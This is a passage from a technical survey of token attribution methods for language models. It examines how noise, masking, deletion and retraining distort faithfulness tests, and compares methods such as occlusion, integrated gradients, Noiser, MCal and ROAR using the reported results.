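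The name movers also show how noise disturbs the model. On clean prompts, they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to it in the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally guide the name movers, the model fully recovered its preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

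In "Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models", Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise to token embeddings puts the model out-of-distribution and breaks its normal mechanisms, but they call this evidence tentative. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming the results from noise are illusory or inflated. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping in other tokens produced sharper peaks than noise did.

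Another difference between the methods could explain part of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" changes the landmark but keeps everything else, including the fact that the sentence is about a place. Noise can destroy that information too, so restoring a layer after noise may recover more information. The higher peak with noise would then be accurate, but it would measure the recovery of more than the landmark's identity.

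The noise in these experiments is also roughly three times as long as a typical embedding, because each number in it has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with only slightly less noise, a model can still complete the prompt correctly. This is less surprising given that a random vector in 1,600 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 XL's embeddings, is almost perpendicular to the line between any two tokens, with only about a fortieth of its length along that line. A model can therefore be robust to long random steps and still be sensitive to a much shorter step towards another token.

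### Noise that keeps the prediction

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, use this tolerance for attribution. Their method limits the noise as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its most likely next token.
2. Draw a random noise vector n.
3. For each token in the prompt, search for the largest factor k at which adding k · n to that token's embedding leaves the prediction unchanged.
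4. Take the smallest of these factors.
5. Add noise of this size to each token in turn. The token's score is the drop in the probability of the original prediction.

Suppose the model predicts "basketball" after "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and the prediction stays the same with noise factors of up to 0.1 for "James", 0.2 for "sport" and 0.5 for "of". Noiser then uses the smallest factor, 0.1, for all three words. It repeats this with ten noise vectors.

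Ghasemi Madani and colleagues hope that the limit keeps inputs in-distribution. A stable prediction doesn't guarantee that, because Feng and colleagues' models kept their answers when all but a word or two of the question was removed. The limit does keep the noise small, but averaging over small random noise can hide a token's effect. If the output is nearly linear close to the token, n and −n change it by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel over many draws. What remains depends on the curvature, so a token with a strong linear effect could get a low score. The changes won't cancel completely over ten draws, so the scores may also be noisy.

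Noiser nevertheless did well on the main test, which used six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families with up to 9 billion parameters. On prompts like the one about basketball, its average faithfulness was 1.81, compared with 0.59 for gradient times input, the best of nine competitors. On two other datasets it scored 5.07 and 5.58, and occlusion came second with 3.01 and 3.67. But this test, like ReAGent's, zeroes parts of the embeddings. It therefore favors methods that predict how a model responds to damaged embeddings, which is close to what Noiser measures.

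A second test avoids damaged embeddings by giving a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the highest-scoring half of the words and asking it to guess the missing completion. It succeeded for 51 percent of the prompts with occlusion's words, 45 percent with Noiser's and 39 percent with LIME's. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues conclude that Noiser beats the existing methods here too, but occlusion's rate is higher in their own figures. The test shows whether the words are informative to another model, so it measures faithfulness only indirectly. Still, Noiser no longer leads when the input consists of real words.

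The smallest tolerated factor isn't always the best noise level either. For both Gemma models, scaling the noise to a typical length of 1 gave higher faithfulness, 1.72 rather than 1.44 for the smaller model and 2.79 rather than 2.18 for the larger.

### Shrinking without turning

Berman and colleagues multiply each token's embedding by its own factor between 0 and 1, which avoids moving embeddings in random directions. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also shrinks embeddings, but it uses the same factor for all tokens.

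A second network, the Explainer, reads the sequence and chooses the factors, which together form a soft mask. The original classifier stays fixed while the Explainer learns to balance four goals:

- The classifier should still find the right class when it reads the masked sequence.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it reads the opposite mask, which uses one minus each factor.
- The mask should reveal neither too much nor too little of the sequence.
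- Neighbouring tokens should get similar factors, so that the explanation consists of continuous stretches.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to 1,878 genera. Each sequence has 1,500 bases, which the model reads as 250 tokens of six. The table gives the accuracy, with every genus counting equally:

| What the classifier gets | Genus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full sequence | 71.67% |
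| Soft mask | 69.88% |
| Soft mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 40.86% |
| Only the stretches that the rounded mask keeps, one at a time | 36.32% |
| Only the stretches that it hides, one at a time | 9.58% |
| Opposite of the soft mask | 5.71% |

The soft mask lowers accuracy by less than two points, and rounding it lowers accuracy by another 29. Rounding turns every factor above 0.5 into 1, which should do little harm because it restores the real embeddings. It turns the other third of the factors into 0, and hardly any of these were at zero before. The average factor over all tokens was 0.73. An embedding multiplied by 0.3 still points in the same direction, and the classifier can still use it, even though the token looks hidden in a picture of the mask. Many transformers also rescale each vector before processing it, which would undo part of the shrinking.

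The drop could also come from the zeros that rounding introduces, which are themselves unfamiliar vectors. The test with separate stretches deletes the hidden tokens and gives the classifier only real ones, yet accuracy is even lower, at 36.32 percent. This suggests that the classifier needed information from the hidden tokens. This evidence isn't conclusive, because cutting a sequence into pieces also breaks connections between them and makes the inputs shorter than those in training.

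This classifier averages the output vectors of all tokens before it chooses a genus, and hiding the whole sequence didn't make it properly uncertain. Berman and colleagues therefore also multiply the output vectors by the mask's factors before averaging. A factor of 0.3 is then also a weight in that average, so the explanation applies to a slightly modified classifier.

It is therefore risky to read a soft mask as a selection of tokens. The classifier does well, at 69.88 percent, when it reads the whole sequence with some parts turned down. This doesn't show that the highlighted parts are enough, and the results with the rounded mask suggest that for many sequences they aren't. Berman and colleagues point out that the highlighted parts do much better than the hidden ones, but the rounded mask keeps two thirds of the tokens, so even a random mask with the same split would probably give the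 kept part an advantage. A fairer comparison would be with random stretches of the same total length, which they don't report.

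## Can a model be trained or corrected to cope with missing tokens?

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and look for inputs it can handle. We can also train the model on texts with missing tokens, or correct its outputs on such texts afterwards. To see why we might do this, we first look at what happens when a model hasn't been trained on such texts.

### The argument from the random seed

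Hase and colleagues made this argument in 2021. It has four steps:

1. People who read attribution scores expect them to show how the model learned, from its data, to treat each token as evidence for or against a decision.
2. If the training data contained no texts with missing tokens, the data don't determine the model's output for them.
3. Other things then determine it, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and the settings that the model's designers chose.
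4. A removal score depends on that output, so it partly reflects things that people don't expect it to reflect.

Suppose we train a single-word sentiment classifier twice with different seeds, and both versions give "pleasant" a 0.80 probability of being positive. The first returns 0.50 for [MASK] and the second returns 0.90. "Pleasant" then scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 in the first version and 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 in the second, even if the two versions agree on every word. Every word's score shifts by the same 0.40, so the ranking of the words stays the same. In longer texts the ranking may change, because "[MASK] bad" and "not [MASK]" are different inputs, and changing the seed can raise the output for one and lower it for the other.

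Step 1 is the easiest to dispute because it is a claim about readers, which Hase and colleagues base on how people usually describe these methods, not on a survey. We also can't infer the size of the effect from this argument. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models per dataset with different seeds, but their main results are accuracies and average test scores, which don't measure how much the explanation of a single text varies.

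### Counterfactual training

One remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every text to the training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Removing the tokens that an explanation would pick might prepare the model better, but a single explanation can take thousands of model runs, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between removal operators. With 80 percent of the tokens removed, attention masking was still 2.23 points better than the zero embedding, but deletion now did well enough that Hase and colleagues recommended it alongside attention masking and [MASK].

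Training a model on damaged copies of texts makes it better at handling such texts, and it also changes what the model's outputs mean. Each copy keeps the original label even if the decisive word is gone, so the positive review "not bad" can turn into "not [MASK]", still labelled positive. The model's best output is therefore the share of positive reviews among all those that fit the visible words. If our invented classifier had been trained this way, its 0.60 for "not [MASK]" would mean that about 60 percent of two-word reviews beginning with "not" are positive. The score of 0.30 for "bad" would then be the amount that "bad" adds to the model's prediction from "not" alone.

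Deleting "not" from the positive review "not bad" leaves a copy that reads "bad" but is still labelled positive, while a real review that reads "bad" is labelled negative. The model can't tell the two apart, so training on both pulls its prediction for the real review towards the middle. Replacing "not" with [MASK] avoids this by marking the gap.

Predictable words should still get low scores after counterfactual training. For example, the classifier can learn to handle "hot air [MASK]" without "balloons". OLM also gave predictable words low scores, but it used a separate language model to guess them, so the scores revealed little about the classifier. With counterfactual training, a low score means that the classifier itself has learned not to need the word.

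Hase and colleagues don't promise that the influence of the seed disappears. They expect the data to outweigh it.

### Masked fine-tuning

Counterfactual training uses four fixed rates, and none is close to the rate in occlusion, which leaves 95 percent of a 20-token text in place. Madsen and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens at random.

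Masking the texts in half of each training batch did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on full texts across 16 datasets. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic question-answering tasks, the larger RoBERTa failed to converge in up to three of five runs. Training on masked texts alone hurt performance on full texts and was often unstable.

Masks based on an explanation aren't random, because they cover the words rated most important. Madsen and colleagues therefore masked texts in the order given by each of nine attribution methods and checked the results with their statistical test for unfamiliar inputs. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, although a few datasets failed when every token was hidden. The test compares these texts with validation texts masked at random in the same way as the training data, so a pass means that the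 model handles deliberate masks like random ones. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't prove an input is familiar.

They then compared the nine methods by masking the top tenth of the tokens, recalculating the scores, masking another tenth, and so on until every token was masked. The figures show how much faster performance fell than under random masking (higher is better) on SST-2 and on bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering task.

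| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Occlusion, absolute values | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Norm of the plain gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |

On SST-2, signed occlusion beat signed integrated gradients by about 20 points and the plain gradient by 39. On bAbI-2, it tied with integrated gradients. The sign made a larger difference than the choice between these two methods. Without the sign, occlusion fell to 16.6 on SST-2, only 3 points ahead of integrated gradients. A signed ranking removes the words that support an answer first and can push the model to the opposite answer, while an unsigned ranking also removes words that count against it.

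The comparison also favours occlusion, because the test masks tokens and occlusion computes its scores the same way. Integrated gradients started from the zero vector, which masked fine-tuning does not expose the models to. A baseline of [MASK] tokens would have suited these models better.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes occlusion more faithful. That is plausible, but they didn't measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning, because the masks in the test would then be unfamiliar to the model and the result invalid. The closest evidence is a comparison with an earlier test that retrains the model after each round of masking. On SST-2, the plain gradient scored 40.4 with masked fine-tuning and 26.1 with retraining, on a scale where 100 means that performance drops to its fully masked level as soon as masking begins. The two tests use different models, and Madsen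 and colleagues call the comparison imperfect.

### Correcting the outputs

Training is expensive, and nobody outside the company can retrain a closed model. MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model frozen and corrects what comes out. Let z be the list of logits, one for each of m classes, that the model returns for a damaged text. MCal replaces it with

u = Wz + b

where W is an m-by-m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. For a question with four possible answers, that makes 20 numbers to learn. If c is the class that the model chose for the full text, MCal picks W and b to minimise the average over many damaged texts of

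loss = log(Σ exp(uₖ)) − u_c

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, but its target is the model's own answer to the full text, not the correct answer. The loss is a convex function of u, and u depends linearly on W and b, so the loss is convex in W and b too. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. (More than one solution can be best, because adding the same number to every entry of u changes no probability.)

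Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They fitted a separate correction for each share of missing words, from 0 to 90 percent. The table gives the missingness bias (lower is better):

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on damaged texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
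| Attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

MCal clearly does best on this measure, but the methods it was compared with are weak. The replacement method is plain deletion, so the table doesn't show how MCal compares with filling gaps with likely words. The fine-tuning removed each word with a probability of one half, while MCal had a separate correction for each removal rate. A single MCal correction typically did worse than retraining. Fine-tuning also left Llama slightly more biased on MedQA than doing nothing, which suggests that it didn't work well there. On brain scans, however, fine-tuning gave the lowest bias of all the methods.

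### Does this repair the explanation?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the outputs. The table is weak evidence for this because its measure depends only on class frequencies, which a correction can restore just by raising the logits of the classes that have become too rare.

A correction can fix the class balance without changing the explanation. With two classes, a single correction can turn the log odds d into a · d + b, where a is positive. In the running example under deletion, the log odds are 2.20 for "not bad", −2.20 for "bad" and −0.41 for "not". With a = 0.5 and b = 1, they become 2.10, −0.10 and 0.80.

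| Token | Occlusion score before | Occlusion score after |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 4.39 | 2.20 |
| "bad" | 2.60 | 1.30 |

The classifier now labels "not" as positive, so the balance of its predictions has changed. But b cancels when we subtract one output from another, and a scales every score equally, so only the heat map's overall strength changes. This also holds for LIME and Shapley values if we compute them from log odds.

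MCal can do more than this when it has several corrections or several classes. If it uses a different value of a for texts with many missing words than for texts with few, the ranking under LIME or SHAP can change. With four classes, a word's new score for answer A is a weighted sum of its old scores for A, B, C and D. The weights are the same for every question, while the classes here are presumably the answer letters, whose content changes each time. If so, W can correct a bias towards A, but it can't recover what the model failed to understand in a damaged question.

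The direct evidence on explanations comes from brain scans. With MCal, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest scored better on sufficiency, and removing them changed the prediction less. Sridhar and colleagues count this smaller change as robustness, but it is the same quantity as comprehensiveness, and a lower value normally counts against an explanation.

For text, Sridhar and colleagues present a case study with GPT-4o-mini. In a question about the side effects of a cancer drug, MCal raised the LIME score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and made "suprapubic", which only describes a location, less dominant. The new heat map looks more medical, but that doesn't make it more faithful, and they call for further tests.

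### Which model do the scores explain?

Training a new classifier on masked texts does not explain why the original classifier rejected an application last month. Hase and colleagues use a similar point against the older argument about unfamiliar inputs. They write that if those inputs had been familiar, "we would be talking about a different model", but their own remedy also produces a different model.

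Training a new model to cope with missing tokens from the start, and then deploying that model, answers the objection with little or no loss of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues require that the model people deploy be the same one whose explanations they measure. This doesn't help with a model that is already in use, and they accept that their method can't be added later. MCal leaves the underlying model unchanged, but the scores describe the model together with its correction.

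A model trained with masked inputs can work differently from the original even if it is equally accurate. In "a brilliant, wonderful film", an ordinary classifier could rely on "brilliant" alone. Masked training hides that word in some copies, which rewards the model for learning to use "wonderful" too. Either adjective can then be enough for the prediction, so occlusion may give both a score close to zero. Masked training could therefore make occlusion underrate redundant words even more, although it makes masks familiar to the model.

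### Models that train on masks anyway

Masked diffusion language models might not need special training to cope with missing tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes them as trained like BERT, but with a randomized masking rate. The model learns to fill in texts with any share of their tokens masked, from none to all, much as in masked fine-tuning but throughout pretraining. One such model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed comparably to Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025).

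Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) designed Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they argue that its training gives [MASK] a learned meaning, "no information at this position", so replacing a token with [MASK] produces an in-distribution input by construction.

That seems right for pretraining, but later training could undo it, as ordinary fine-tuning did with RoBERTa. If a developer fine-tunes a diffusion model on whole prompts and masks only the answers, the model may likewise lose its ability to handle prompts with missing tokens. [MASK] also marks a word to guess, so we should again expect low scores for predictable words.

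Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require a faithful explanation to have both validity, which means that the inputs are familiar to the model, and agreement, which means that the scores correctly predict the effect of intervening on the model. Valid inputs don't guarantee agreement. In the review with two adjectives, the occlusion scores add up to a drop of 0.02, but masking both adjectives causes a drop of 0.43. This could happen even in a model that handles masks perfectly.

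Whether diffusion models give better token scores in practice is an open question. The four interpretability measures that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues track as their models grow all concern concepts inside the model, not input tokens. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, write that attribution for these models "remains largely unaddressed", and propose a version of integrated gradients for them:

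1. Stop the model at one round of filling in, and keep the words it has chosen so far.
2. Run it once with the prompt and once with every prompt token masked, and save the activations of one layer from both runs.
3. Follow a straight line between the two sets of activations, and add up the gradients of the log probability of the chosen words.

The scores add up to the effect of unmasking the whole prompt, and both the masked and unmasked prompts can be written as tokens. The activations along the line between them still don't correspond to any prompt, so using masks the model was trained on makes the baseline more sensible but doesn't solve the problem with the path.

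Aswal and Hudelot tried this on DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters adapted from GPT-2. In one task, the model reads a list of invented facts and has to follow a chain of them to choose between two answers. The scores that favoured the model's answer concentrated on the facts in the correct chain, and did so about as much when the model chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts but misuses them.

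The same result would appear if the scores didn't track what decided the answer. Masking the highlighted facts and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these explanations, and a diffusion model should be well suited to that test. Aswal and Hudelot leave such interventions, and larger models, to future work.

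## How can explanations be tested without invalid inputs?

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve all test an explanation by removing tokens, so each needs a removal operator, as occlusion does. If an explanation picks a single token, its comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without that token), which is also the token's occlusion score. Occlusion picks the token with the highest score, so no method can beat it on this test if the test and occlusion use the same operator. This holds for every model, even one whose output is meaningless when tokens are missing. When an explanation picks several tokens, another method can score higher because tokens interact, but occlusion still has an advantage.

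### Each metric favours its own operator

Pham and colleagues measured this advantage for BERT classifiers. They computed occlusion scores with four operators, then removed the top-scoring words one at a time until a fifth of the text was gone. One version of the test deletes the words and the other replaces them with BERT's best guess. The table gives the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) for SST-2 and for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the deciding words.

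| Test | Scores from likely words | Scores from [PAD] | Scores from [UNK] | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deleting | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, replacing | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, deleting | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, replacing | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Scores computed by replacing words with likely alternatives ranked last when the test deleted words and first when it replaced them. Scores computed by deleting words always ranked first under the deletion test, but on SST-2 they ranked last under the replacement test. The winners were the same when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words. Someone who ran only one test would have found a clear winner, but a different one under each test.

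Using the same operator for the scores and the test can't fully explain the difference, since scores based on [PAD] and [UNK] also beat those based on likely words when the test deletes words. The rest of the difference probably comes from predictable words, whose likely-word scores are near zero even if deleting them changes the output a lot. If the test uses BERT to fill the gap instead, BERT's replacement tends to be close to the original, so the test hardly penalises the low score.

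*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. (An insertion test starts from an emptied input and adds the top-scoring parts back.) For example, in the Jacobian Scopes experiments on the smaller Gemma model, the gaps between methods disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros.

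Some tests are circular even though they don't remove tokens one by one. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure of faithfulness that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. Integrated gradients passes by construction, even with a baseline that makes no sense.

### Scores for models that expect gaps

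If the problem is that models weren't trained on texts with missing tokens, training them on such texts should change the metrics. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with models given their counterfactual training. One of the explanation methods they tested was random search, which draws random sets of tokens, computes the metric for each and keeps the best set. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points (higher is better).

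| Dataset | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, trained on gaps | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | 39.75 | 28.57 |

Every score fell, by as much as 24.16 points for random search on BoolQ. The ranking of the two methods also changed on that dataset, although the confidence intervals overlap. Sufficiency changed less, except on SNLI, where it worsened by 16.92 points for random search.

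Hase and colleagues attribute the fall to the unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary model often makes near-certain predictions on damaged text, so a search can easily find a set of tokens that sends its confidence to 0 or 1. This seems plausible, but the trained models may also have learned to use redundant clues, so removing some words really does affect their predictions less. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compares two different models.

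Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but random search optimises the metric directly and LIME doesn't. Hase and colleagues then tested parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that improve the metric. It scored 72.78 on comprehensiveness for the ordinary model on BoolQ.

They recommend this search for models trained on inputs with gaps, where they are comfortable optimising the metrics. That is reasonable if we define a good explanation as a set of tokens with a high score, but then the score can't also be independent evidence that the explanation is good.

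### Retraining the model

ROAR retrains the model on inputs with gaps before measuring anything, so the model is tested on the kind of input it was trained on. Retraining also seems to remove most of the operator bias. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's words and retrained, accuracies at 10, 20 and 30 percent removal were 76.79, 71.95 and 67.62 percent with deletion scores, and 77.36, 71.56 and 67.68 percent with likely-word scores. Likely-word scores no longer had a visible advantage from using the same operator as the test.

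ROAR takes a lot of computation. Pham and colleagues trained five models for each of three removal rates, so testing one method with one operator took 15 training runs. ROAR also needs an explanation for every training example, and SST-2 has about 70,000 phrases and sentences. As Hase and colleagues point out, ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single review is right.

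ROAR can also give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose a classifier relies on "brilliant" in "a brilliant, wonderful film" and ignores "wonderful". A faithful explanation picks "brilliant", and ROAR removes it. The retrained model learns to use "wonderful" and is as accurate as the original, so the explanation appears to have picked an unimportant word.

The recursive form of ROAR addresses this by removing a few words, retraining, explaining the new model, and removing the words that now score highest. In the example, the next round removes "wonderful" and accuracy finally falls. Bastings and colleagues report that Madsen and co-workers tested LSTM networks this way in 2021 and found that the best method depends on the task. However, the rounds must run one after another, and each produces a model less like the original.

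Both forms may also leak the label. The removed words depend on how the original model classified the text, so their positions can carry information about the class. If an explanation always picked the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, a new model could infer the label from the position of the [MASK]. Accuracy would stay high, and the test would underestimate the importance of the words the explanation had picked.

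### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues test attribution methods by planting tokens instead of removing them, which provides a known answer for any method. These are the same planted tokens that showed how much the baseline matters for integrated gradients. The researchers copy some training texts, insert made-up tokens at random positions in the copies, and set the labels by a rule, such as "the label is 1 if #1 appears". The copies enlarge the dataset by 20 percent.

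On new texts with planted tokens, the BERT models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, against 50 percent for models trained on the original data, so the planted tokens must have determined the answer. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The results were very similar in another version of the test, where the rule always contradicted the review's original label.

Real shortcuts often involve several words, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, so Bastings and colleagues also planted rules with two tokens. In one, a token determines the label only if another special token is present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table shows the share of the planted tokens that each method put at the top on SST-2:

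| Model and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, LIME with [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME with [UNK] | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is nearly perfect for BERT but finds only half of a two-token rule for the LSTM. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A good result on one architecture therefore doesn't carry over to another, and there is no reason to assume that a good result on BERT applies to a current language model.

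Because this test does not itself remove tokens, it can also compare the ways that explanation methods remove them. With BERT, LIME did better in almost every configuration when it replaced words with [UNK] than with [MASK], and worse on average when it deleted them. On the token-in-context rule for SST-2, it scored 0.88 with [UNK] and 0.62 with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned during fine-tuning to handle [UNK], which appeared in the training data, but not [MASK].

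The sum of a gradient's entries, which changes if we rotate the embedding space, also did badly. It ranked BERT's single planted token first only 39 to 44 percent of the time.

A planted token is unusually easy to find because it decides the label alone or with one other token. Most reviews spread the evidence over many words, and the test doesn't show whether a method divides credit among them correctly. It also doesn't check the signs of the scores, which favors the gradient norm because its scores are unsigned. Each result comes from a single training run. The test takes modest compute for a small classifier, but it requires changing the training data, so it can't be applied to a model that is already in use.

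*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution methods against known answers without new training. It takes 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit and checks whether the methods rank the features affected by the edit above random ones. These features are patterns inside the model, rather than input tokens, and are found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits up internal activations. SHAP scored 0.52 for removals and 0.79 for insertions, where 0.5 is chance. The expected answers are less certain than with planted tokens, because the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 77 percent of the removals and 70 percent of the insertions.

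### Letting an editor rewrite the text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh keep the model and its training data unchanged and use a second language model, the editor, to write the altered texts. They train the editor on texts with 5 to 50 percent of the tokens masked, each followed by its label and the original text, so that it learns to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. The test then goes as follows:

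1. Mask the 10 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest.
2. Give the editor the masked text with a different label, for example "negative" for a review that the classifier called positive.
3. Run the classifier on the editor's version. If its prediction changes, stop.
4. Otherwise mask another 10 percent and try again, up to 50 percent.

An explanation method scores well if the editor needs to change few tokens. With the smallest of the three editors, Pythia 1.4B, at most 1.7 percent of the rewritten reviews were out-of-distribution for instruction-tuned Gemma, compared with 20 to 100 percent for deletion, masking and the other operators. By the same threshold, about 1 percent of the original reviews were out-of-distribution too. The rate for rewritten reviews was higher with the largest editor, GPT-J, at 6 to 11 percent.

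For the fine-tuned version of Gemma, all the operators produced similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the instruction-tuned version, the three editors still produced similar rankings, but deletion, [MASK], [UNK] and attention masking produced rankings that differed from the editors' and from one another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to out-of-distribution inputs. They are probably right, but the editors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were trained on the same task with the same kind of examples and may share the same biases.

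This table shows the average share of tokens that Pythia 1.4B had to change on SST-2, in percent (lower is better):

| Source of the ranking | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Occlusion with a zero embedding | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 |

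Integrated gradients did no better than random choice, but it started from the zero vector and used only five points on the path. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

The editor keeps its texts fluent by adding new words, but those words can also affect the verdict. In "a film about a dog", it could replace the second "a" with "an awful", which would turn the verdict negative even though "a" contributed nothing to the original verdict. A method therefore scores well on this test if it finds places where a change has a large effect in either direction, which is close to what a gradient norm measures. In the test with masked fine-tuning, which removes words and adds none, signed occlusion did far better than the gradient norm.

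The test also takes a lot of computation because the editor must be trained for each dataset and must write up to five new versions of every text for every attribution method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may change the label by exploiting the classifier's own shortcuts, and they have tried the test only on classification.

### How methods from 2026 test themselves

Despite these alternatives, developers of new methods still mostly test them by removing tokens. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace the direction that raises the answer's logit back through a language model to each input position. A token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector and the token's embedding. The score therefore estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding were zero, and their test replaces embeddings with zeros.

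The test measures the probability of the right answer after zeroing the tokens ranked most important, and again after zeroing all the others. The total score is the second measurement minus the first. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 28.09 for completing facts, 74.78 for questions about a passage and 30.17 for film reviews. The best competitors, all based on attention, scored 19.57, 72.40 and 11.89.

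The match between score and test can't explain all of this lead. Gradient times input also estimates the effect of a zero embedding, yet on the facts it scored 8.69, hardly more than the 8.56 for random tokens. But the comparison left out occlusion with zeros, which no method could beat at choosing the first token to zero. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may create out-of-distribution artifacts, and checked their scores against activation patching. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 attention heads, which is encouraging for heads, but there was no such check for tokens. Repeating the token test with deletion or padding would show how much of the lead depends on the zeros.

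*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) similarly matches its test to its method. It derives scores from attention and tests them by blocking attention to the chosen tokens. This keeps the other tokens in their positions, but the method and the test then both rely on attention.

HETA overlaps with its test more directly, because its score includes the effect of masking a token and its main test damages the embeddings. The results for competing methods also raise doubts. On prompts with distant links, ReAGent scored only 1.68 for GPT-J, although its own developers had reported an average of 5.40 on the same measure and kind of prompt. They also used other models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a competitor's score can evidently vary a lot depending on who runs the test. Pramanik and colleagues also compare HETA's scores with evidence labelled by GPT-4o and GPT-5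 Thinking, though they call it human-annotated in one place. That comparison shows only whether the scores match the choices of other language models.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, use this kind of agreement as their main test. They had GPT-4.1 rank the words that justify a label, and found that their method matched its ranking better than integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP did. The test needs no removal operator, but GPT-4.1's ranking is based only on the text, not on how the tested model reached its answer. A faithful explanation would therefore score badly if the tested model had relied on a planted token.

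Their method is also unusually hard to justify without a faithfulness test. It finds the main patterns in a model's internal vectors at one layer and ranks tokens by how strongly they contribute to those patterns. The formula doesn't use the model's answer, so replacing the final layer with random numbers would change the answer but leave every score the same.

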